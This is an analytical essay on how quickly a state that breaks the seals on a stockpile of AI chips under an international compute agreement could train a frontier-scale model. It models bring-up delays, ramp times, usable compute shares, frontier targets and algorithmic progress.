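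If the shortage stretched the ramp from four months to eight, the state would accumulate 1 × 10^27 FLOP by month six, half as much as with the four-month ramp, and 6 × 10^27 by month twelve. If, in addition, only 80% of the chips survived, the totals would be 8 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^27. The slower ramp reduces total compute more at first, but the shortfall stops growing once the last chips come online. Dead chips keep reducing output every month, and by month fourteen losing 20% of the chips would have reduced the total by as much as the slower ramp.

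### A state that prepares in advance

A government planning a breakout would presumably line up cables and electricians before it broke the seals. It could also stockpile spare parts, reserve power, write the software and rehearse the restart on chips it was allowed to run. This work would not count toward the delay after breakout, just as xAI's 122 days do not include the months it spent preparing.

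Suppose that preparation cuts the delay to two weeks and the ramp to one month.

| Months since breakout | Base case | Prepared state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 12 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

The prepared state has 16 times as much compute at month three but less than 1.5 times as much at month twelve. From month six onward, its lead stays at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or three months of full output. Preparation therefore makes a large difference if other countries need to respond within a few months, but a modest one if they have a year.

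A two-week delay is plausible for chips still in a powered hall, since xAI needed only 19 days even though it had to install its racks. The one-month ramp is more doubtful, because it requires starting a million H100-equivalents in a month, four times Colossus 2's best pace, and a fault in shared coolant, software or networking could hold up many rows at once. With a two-month ramp, the prepared state would have 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by month three, still twelve times the base case.

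The state would also have to prepare in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, about a hundredth of what the stockpile needs, so a hall for the whole stockpile would be very hard to hide. A hall that openly runs permitted models would not attract suspicion, and the state could store spare cables in any ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would have a better chance of preventing a quick restart if they removed the power equipment from the sealed halls, because large transformers and turbines are much harder to replace in secret than cables.

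## How much of the accumulated compute can go into one model

By month six of the base case, the state has performed 2 × 10^27 training operations, but they did not all go into one model. Engineers use many of the operations to find out how to build the final model, and a training run that starts in month four cannot use chip time from month three. But a state that starts from an existing model can skip much of the work.

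### Experiments and failed runs

Before the final run, which produces the finished model, developers test ideas at several scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its compute spending in 2024. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it, which brought total R&D compute spending to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total.

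Most of the $500 million probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Mid-range values give about 250,000 chip-months, costing $390 million, so about 8% of the R&D budget went to OpenAI's largest model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but it relies on a rough estimate for the company's video models and falls to about 12% without them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

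These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If experiments achieved half the utilization, a final run with 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the operations. But 10% is the right figure for the base case, which assumes 40% utilization for every chip, whatever it is running. The final run's share of operations then equals its share of chip time, which is roughly its share of spending.

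A state building one model in a hurry could probably put more than 10% of its compute into that model. OpenAI's research also served later models and other products, whereas the state could copy a published design and test it at small scale before the breakout. The state would also have no customers to serve. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Dean forecast that a leading company would eventually give 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to generating data and 20% to training runs, so training runs would get about a quarter of the compute used for those three purposes.

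### Starting early or waiting for more chips

A developer chooses a model's size before pretraining, based on the compute it expects to have. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments suggested using roughly 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP calls for about 900 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^27 FLOP calls for nearly 3 trillion weights and about 60 trillion tokens.

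If more chips arrive than planned, the state can train the smaller model it had planned for longer, but the extra compute achieves less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a model trained on seven times the ideal amount of text is only as good as a well-proportioned one trained with 63% of the compute. Adding chips also means stopping the run, dividing the work differently and testing the new arrangement.

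Suppose, as a simplification, that a run can use only the chips that are working when it starts. If the state starts at month s of the base case, no later than month six, and stops at month T, the run receives:

training FLOP = 10^27 × (s − 2)/4 × (T − s)

Starting a training run later gives it more chips but less time. For deadlines up to month ten, the best time to start is halfway between month two, when the first chips start running, and the deadline. For later deadlines, it is month six, when the whole stockpile is running.

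| Deadline (month) | Best start (month) | Chips in the run | FLOP in the run | Share of accumulated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 125,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 500,000 | 1 × 10^27 | 50% |
| 9 | 5.5 | 875,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 61% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 million | 6 × 10^27 | 75% |

The right choice depends on when the state expects other countries to stop it. If it waits for the full stockpile, it has no model at month six. If it fears an attack in month six and starts in month four, but the attack never comes, the run reaches 4 × 10^27 FLOP by month twelve instead of the 6 × 10^27 it would have reached by waiting. Starting at month 2.5 on 125,000 chips would be much worse, because that run would reach only 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by month twelve.

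With a month-six deadline, the state can use 5 × 10^26 operations for experiments before the main run starts. Chips that arrive later can perform another 5 × 10^26 operations to generate data. Because this compute is outside the main run, it would be a mistake to allot half the total to the run and then subtract all the compute for experiments from that half.

The state can also put more of its accumulated compute into one model by enlarging the run partway through. One well-timed expansion raises the maximum share during the ramp from a half to two thirds, and three expansions raise it to four fifths. Expanding a run may be easier than it once was. Rahman describes a 2026 training method that tolerates partial hardware failures and different kinds of chips within a single run.

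### The longest worthwhile run

A 2022 Epoch AI essay on the longest worthwhile training run made the general argument for waiting: chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. Suppose these improvements raise the effective speed of a new run at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts at time s and ends at T then achieves effective compute proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. At the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress Epoch AI assumed, the longest worthwhile run was 14 or 15 months.

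The chips in a sealed stockpile, by contrast, do not improve, so once the ramp is over, only better algorithms give the state a reason to wait. MIRI, in explaining its compute thresholds, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. At threefold a year, the longest worthwhile run is about 11 months, and at tenfold it would be about five. Longer runs would make sense if an agreement had slowed research.

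Developers also depend less on a single uninterrupted run than the 2022 argument assumed. They can apply new methods to a model they have already pretrained, so starting early no longer ties them to old algorithms throughout training. In a December 2026 forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, one outside commenter guesses from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining from earlier versions of their models.

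### Batch size and communication

Training updates a model's weights after each batch of text. To use more chips, engineers must either enlarge the batch or give each chip less of it. Larger batches make each update more accurate, but beyond some point the extra accuracy hardly speeds up learning. Giving each chip less of the batch lowers utilization, as Meta's measurements showed.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with batches of up to 16 million tokens, or about 1,000 tokens for each of 16,384 chips. If a million chips shared a batch of that size, each would get 16 tokens. Keeping 1,000 tokens per chip would require a batch of a billion tokens, and 60 trillion tokens of text would then allow only about 60,000 updates, compared with roughly a million in Meta's run. A state could use several times as many chips as Meta without such small shares per chip or so few updates, but a single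 conventional run on the whole stockpile would be far outside anything Meta did in that run.

One way around the problem is to train several copies of the model on different text and combine them from time to time. The copies drift apart between combinations, which wastes some of the compute. In the cases Rahman models, drift leaves the run with 15% to 90% of its nominal compute, and smaller models lose more. Those cases involve many small clusters linked by ordinary internet connections, so a state with ten large sites and fast fiber between them should lose much less. Rahman also cites a 2025 study concluding that developers could link 23 large data centers, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, for a single run.

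A state could also avoid the largest runs by pretraining the model on 300,000 chips while the others generated data or tested the next stage of training. Less compute would go into the final model, but the state would take less risk on an untried setup.

Even a well-managed fleet has some idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's compute in which 7% is idle, counting spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in use.

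### Data and training environments

The 60 trillion tokens for a 10^27-FLOP run are about four times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. A state could collect text before the breakout without using the sealed chips. But if it also needed model-generated text, it would have to produce that on permitted chips beforehand or use part of the stockpile's compute.

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with a way of grading the model's attempts. A programming environment might contain a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. Engineers have to try environments out on a capable model, because models often find ways to pass the tests without doing the task. Much of the work of developing environments needs people and ordinary computers more than AI chips, so a state could do it before breaking out, though the MIRI draft's restrictions on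 research would force it to work in secret.

A delay in preparation wastes more compute the later it occurs in the ramp. A one-month delay in the data at month three would waste less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP of chip time. After month six, the same delay would waste 10^27 FLOP, an eighth of the first year's compute.

### Starting from saved weights

The state would probably not need to train a model from scratch, as assumed so far, because a government could keep copies of the existing models that its permitted chips run. It could then use its compute to train those models further.

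OpenAI's models suggest how much reinforcement learning can add. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports from Kaplan's figures that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss but scores only 137.

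The reinforcement learning also took little compute. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending assumed that further training for each early reasoning model, including o1 and a preview of o3, took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the model it started from. It estimated that GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Together these ranges imply between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. The base-case stockpile accumulates the higher figure about ten days after the first chips come on, or about 17 days at the lower utilization typical of reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the experiments OpenAI needed to develop the method, but a later developer could skip many of them.

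The MIRI draft agreement counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. An agreement can't stop people from using those whose weights are already public, but it can stop large modifications, which is why the cap for old models is tighter.

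A single limit of 10^24 FLOP on new training would have let a developer add that much training to the largest Llama 3 model, which had already received 38 times as much. Counting the original training toward the limit would have banned even small adjustments to such models. The separate cap avoids both problems. It is also at the bottom of the range implied for OpenAI's reasoning models, so it would probably have blocked most of them.

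The cap matters mainly before a breakout, when it limits how much anyone can improve the old models. The base-case stockpile would pass 10^23 FLOP within a day of the first chips coming online. After that, the saved weights reduce the training needed to reach a dangerous model by however much training they replace.

Suppose a dangerous model requires 10^27 FLOP and the saved weights already account for 90% of it. If all the accumulated compute went into the model, the state would finish it by month 4.8 starting from scratch, or by month 2.9 starting from the saved weights. Needing a tenth of the compute shortens the time after the first chips come on by a factor of only about three, because accumulated compute grows with the square of time during the ramp, and it does not shorten the bring-up delay before then.

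Further training leaves a saved model's size and basic design unchanged, and more reinforcement learning may not make up for weak pretraining. A state whose best weights were several years old might do better to train a new model with newer methods.

### A range for the usable share

The ranges below are judgments about what share of the base case's accumulated compute could go into the final training of one model. The low case is close to the share a company usually uses, with a further deduction at month three because the chips have only just started running. In the central case, the state follows a known design and reserves chips for experiments and data. The high case assumes that everything is ready in advance and that engineers can expand the run as chips arrive.

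| Month | Accumulated FLOP | Low | Central | High | Central estimate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^27 | 10% | 30% | 65% | 6 × 10^26 |
| 12 | 8 × 10^27 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4 × 10^27 |

A state with saved weights could come closer to the high case early on. Chips can generate answers for reinforcement learning largely independently, so new chips can join as they come online, and Rahman notes that reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across sites. Its lower utilization partly offsets this advantage. If the state used half the chip time accumulated by month three, at 40% of the usual output per chip, it would have put 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP into further training, more than the highest figure implied for OpenAI's early reasoning models.

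## The frontier compute used for comparison

How soon a breakout becomes dangerous depends on how much training compute the state needs, and people may have any of four targets in mind.

### Four possible targets

One point of comparison is the agreement's cap on training compute, which is 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. Comparing a stockpile with the cap shows how soon a state could train a model using more compute than the rules allow. Training such a model would violate the agreement, but the model might be no better than those everyone already has.

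Another comparison point is the compute used to train the best models available when the agreement began. It gives an estimate of the date by which the state could train such a model from scratch. A government that kept the old models' weights would not need to do that, so for it the date is roughly when it could have put as much new training into a model as the original developer did.

A third target is the frontier that rivals outside the agreement have since reached. This target matters if some countries never joined or have already left, because the state may then be trying to catch up rather than get ahead.

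The last target is the compute needed for a specified dangerous capability, such as doing AI research without human help. Other governments care most about this target, but nobody knows how much compute it requires. MIRI explains that developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but can't reliably predict what it will be able to do. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. In that case, no limit on stockpiles would help, because a single H100 could perform that many operations in about three days. The reader concluded that an agreement should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

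The right target also depends on what a government fears. MIRI gives the example of someone worried about job losses, who might want no model ever to surpass those that existed before the agreement. MIRI itself mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes lies well beyond the old frontier. It proposes a cap below that frontier only because it doesn't know how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

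### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training new models above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and supervision for runs between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but not for smaller runs.

Supervised runs would probably have to use algorithms that existed before the agreement. MIRI describes the two thresholds as gambles that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and those algorithms, or with 10^22 FLOP and better algorithms developed in secret.

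The Strict Threshold was already low in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that two near-frontier models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI says a training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. It chose a low number partly because it expected the agreement to start a year or two later, when the same compute would produce a better model.

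Existing laws use higher thresholds. A commenter on MIRI's post cites 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Anthropic supported the California law but has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

A low cap is harder to enforce because, as MIRI notes, inspectors would detect a 10^26-FLOP run on 100,000 chips much more easily than a 10^24-FLOP run on 1,000. MIRI calculates that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold at full 16-bit speed, or five years at 40% utilization.

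### What frontier models take to train

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is one of the better estimates, because the number of H100-hours is known. Epoch AI multiplied those hours by a price of roughly $2.05 each to get a cost of about $490 million, which implies 240 million H100-hours, or 330,000 chip-months. At 40% utilization, that would give only 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to average nearly 60% of their 16-bit peak, which is more plausible if xAI did much of the training at 8 bits.

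Most other estimates are much weaker. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) warns that they are mostly indirect and can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that half of the notable models have no estimate, and that these are mainly frontier models. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but labels the number speculative. It based the estimate partly on the likely size of an earlier Claude model and of competitors' models.

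In December 2026, Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less, according to a forum thread by backslashN. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家.

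If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, a comparison with Grok 4 makes breakout look slower than it would be. A state wants a model as capable as the best ones and has no reason to match the largest training run. By 2025, the most capable models were not necessarily those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain GPT-5, but OpenAI used less. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged its very large GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

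The word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure leaves room for exceptions, though, and those could be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the larger model Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic can't see their data. A range from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable stand-in for the frontier at the end of 2026, but the compute used for a particular leading model could lie outside it.

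### How long each stockpile would take

The table shows how many months after breakout each stockpile's accumulated compute reaches each target, assuming the base-case delay, ramp and utilization for every stockpile.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI cap) | 10^26 FLOP (above most 2026 Claude models) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's guess for a 2027 model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
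| 10 million | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 14 | 54 | 154 |

A state with 10 million chips would reach Grok 4's total training compute in 2.6 months, two of which it would spend waiting for the first chips to start. The same wait matters little for a state with 10,000 chips, which would then have to run them for more than four years.

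The numbers in between result from the ramp. While chips are still coming online, a stockpile a tenth the size takes only about 3.2 times as long to reach the same total, counting from when the first chips start. Once every chip is running, any further computing takes it ten times as long. A stockpile needs at least 250,000 chips to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the ramp ends, but only 50,000 to reach 10^26.

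Removing 90% of a large stockpile therefore adds little delay. Cutting 10 million chips to 1 million delays reaching Grok 4's training compute by 1.4 months. Removing the power equipment from the sealed halls might lengthen the bring-up delay from two months to three, which would add almost as much time without destroying any chips. Cutting 1 million chips to 100,000 adds another five months. Only the cut from 100,000 to 10,000 adds years, and it adds just nine months if the target is 10^26 FLOP.

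Uncertainty about frontier compute matters most for small stockpiles. Lowering the target from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP shortens the time needed by about a month for a state with a million chips, but by more than three years for a state with 10,000 chips.

The choice of comparison could also decide whether the smaller state has any realistic chance. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. In nine months of full operation, 10,000 chips perform 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly enough for a 10^26-FLOP model but less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took. The 54 months in the table are best read as a sign that 10,000 chips could not reach Grok 4's total in any sensible run.

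These times also assume that all the accumulated compute goes into one model. If only 30% of it did, reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 3.2 months with 10 million chips, 5.7 months with 1 million and 21 months with 100,000. Starting from saved weights would shorten these times.

### Why equal ramps flatter the largest stockpiles

In the table, every stockpile takes four months to reach full operation. A state with 10 million chips would have to start 2.5 million a month, about ten times the pace of Colossus 2's fastest period, and find between 5 and 20 gigawatts of power. But a state with 10,000 chips could probably start them all within days of one another.

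Suppose instead that every state can start 250,000 chips a month, the base-case pace, until it runs out. The bring-up delay is still two months.

| H100-equivalents | Months to 10^26 FLOP, four-month ramp | Months to 10^26 FLOP, equal pace | Months to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four-month ramp | Months to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
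| 100,000 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 12 | 54 | 52 |

Nine million extra chips are then useless for the first six months, because the state is still working through its first million. Destroying them would not delay either target. Even cutting the stockpile from a million chips to 100,000 would delay reaching 10^26 FLOP by only about nine days.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the state stored its chips. If they are still racked in powered halls, ten times as many chips probably come with ten times as many halls, each with its own power supply, so the ramps could be about equally long. If the chips are in warehouses, the number of crews and available halls limits the pace, so the equal-pace columns are more realistic.

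### A frontier that keeps moving

The times so far assume a fixed compute target, but Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. It also finds that training compute across AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money.

This pace may not last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects frontier developers to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips in each run, but recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that some are using additional compute for other purposes. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter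 of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of its new models still took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI had extrapolated from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, which now looks high.

Developers could train much larger models at short notice. Lee (December 2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could perform 4.5 × 10^27 operations in three months, nine times the total used to train Grok 4. A rival with a site like that outside the agreement could use more training compute than the frontier models of the time.

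How quickly the outside frontier moves depends on which countries have not paused. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they expect the next closest developer to need a couple of years. The distribution of chips also suggests that the frontier would move more slowly if both countries paused. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else.

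Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the remaining countries would need about 15 months to reach the amount of compute the United States and China have now. The MIRI draft's export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent this.

Suppose the controls fail, and the largest outside training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the time of the breakout and grows fivefold a year. Comparing this run with all the compute the state has accumulated favors the state, because not all of that compute could go into one model. Even so, a state with 100,000 chips never catches up. It comes closest after about eleven months, when it has a third of the compute of the largest outside run, and then falls further behind. The base-case state catches up after 4.8 months, compared with 4.0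 months if the outside run did not grow, and stays ahead until about month 29.

On these assumptions, a state needs at least 310,000 chips to catch up at all. This minimum grows fivefold for each year the outsiders advance before the breakout, to about 1.6 million chips after one year and 7.8 million after two. A state with a million sealed chips could therefore catch up only if it broke out within about nine months of when the outside frontier stood at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

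### When the other side opens its own stockpile

If both sides have sealed chips and one breaks out, the other's most natural response may be to break out too. Plan A expects this, so it fixes each side's share of the stored compute in advance.

Suppose the base-case state has a million chips and its rival has 7.2 million, the same ratio as the Chinese and American shares of compute. Both have the same delays, but the rival breaks its seals only after detecting the first breakout. Counting from that breakout, the rival's accumulated compute overtakes the state's at month 3.6 if detection takes one month, at month 5.2 if it takes two, and at month 6.8 if it takes three.

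Cutting both stockpiles by 90% would leave each side with less compute by these dates, but the rival would catch up just as fast. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead therefore has more reason to negotiate over each side's share of the chips than over the total number.

If the two sides have equal shares, the side that responds never catches up. If it starts two months late, it stays behind by two months of full output, which is a quarter of the first side's total at month twelve and a shrinking fraction after that. If the state that breaks out has the larger stockpile, the gap keeps growing.

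Total compute matters again if a fixed amount is enough for a decisive advantage, because the side that reaches that amount first may win even if its rival would have overtaken it later. If the amount is 10^26 FLOP and the rival responds after one month, the state with a million chips reaches it at month 2.9, about two weeks before its much larger rival. If both stockpiles were a tenth the size, the rival would reach it at month 4.1 and the state at month 4.8, more than three weeks later.

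## How algorithmic progress shrinks the stockpile that matters

A stockpile too small to matter today could matter in a few years, even if nobody adds chips, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data.

### The critical stockpile

Suppose that a model of some fixed capability takes C FLOP to train today and that efficiency improves by a factor a each year. The same capability will take C/a in a year's time, C/a² a year later, and so on:

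target compute after y years = C / a^y

The critical stockpile is the smallest one that reaches the target within a chosen time T after breakout. Once the ramp is over, a stockpile has performed 10^21 × (T − d − r/2) operations per chip, where d is the bring-up delay and r is the length of the ramp. Therefore:

critical stockpile = target compute / (10^21 × (T − d − r/2))

If the deadline falls during the ramp, (T − d)²/2r replaces the last bracket. In both cases, the denominator depends only on the deadline and the delays. If these stay the same, the critical stockpile shrinks in proportion to the target compute, so a threefold gain in efficiency cuts the number of chips needed to a third.

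The table assumes an initial target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the estimated training compute for Grok 4), a six-month deadline, and the base-case delays and utilization.

| Years of progress | Critical stockpile at 1.5-fold a year | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 167,000 | 83,000 | 42,000 |
| 2 | 111,000 | 28,000 | 6,900 |
| 3 | 74,000 | 9,300 | 1,200 |
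| 5 | 33,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

The smallest stockpiles would start up much faster than the base case assumes, so the critical sizes at the bottom of the table are probably too high.

Better algorithms reduce the time a given stockpile needs by a smaller proportion than they reduce the compute target, because they don't shorten the bring-up delay. A state with 10,000 chips needs 54 months to reach the initial target. After two years of threefold progress a year, the target is a ninth as large and the state needs about 9.6 months. With sixfold progress a year, it needs about 5.3. For a state with a million chips, the time falls only from 4.0 months to 2.7 or 2.3. Algorithmic progress therefore shortens the time most for stockpiles that looked harmless at the outset.

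With threefold algorithmic progress, the state with 10,000 chips would finish sooner if it left them sealed for two years and then trained for 9.6 months than if it broke out immediately and trained for 54 months with the old algorithms.

### How researchers measure the rate

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate from image recognition. The compute developers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also warned that such figures may understate progress, because nobody can measure the efficiency of reaching a capability until someone has reached it, and progress before that point may be faster. This matters for breakout because the capability that other governments fear most is one that no model has yet shown.

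*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the standard reference for language models. It fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating their performance to their size, training data and date. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

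Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since pointed out a weakness in its statistical model, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%. To compare models over a longer period, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

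capability = k × log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much a model's capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can lower log F by Δb/k and still reach the same capability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models of different sizes trained in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which had the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

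The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations gave estimates of fivefold and fourfold, and the third gave twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty, the range is from no progress to 50-fold a year. A separate calculation that tracked the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, gave about ninefold.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, got still higher numbers in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025). For each of several capability levels, he measured how quickly the least compute any model had needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the mean, weighted by his confidence in each level, was 57-fold.

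Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and one commenter therefore called the method unreliable. Dropping two models lowered the weighted mean from 57 to 44. Some of the newer models' scores may also come from tuning for benchmarks, or from using more compute to answer questions, which does not count as training. But the same commenter forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one capability level, and agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

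Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to repeat what someone else has already done. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. In one early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the original training compute. Distillation doesn't help developers surpass the teacher, though. A state trying to match an existing model should expect progress closer to the catch-up rate, provided it can still run a suitable teacher. The frontier rate is the better guide if the state is trying to build something no one has built.

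In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Threefold and sixfold are therefore reasonable working values, but neither is an upper limit.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula C/a^y assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. The 2024 study tested a version of its model without that assumption and concluded that dropping it made a negligible difference. The Rosetta Stone study kept the assumption because its data were too limited to test it.

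In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

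Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the transformer's advantage there was 352-fold. The Chinchilla experiments made possible a better balance between model size and training data, which added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

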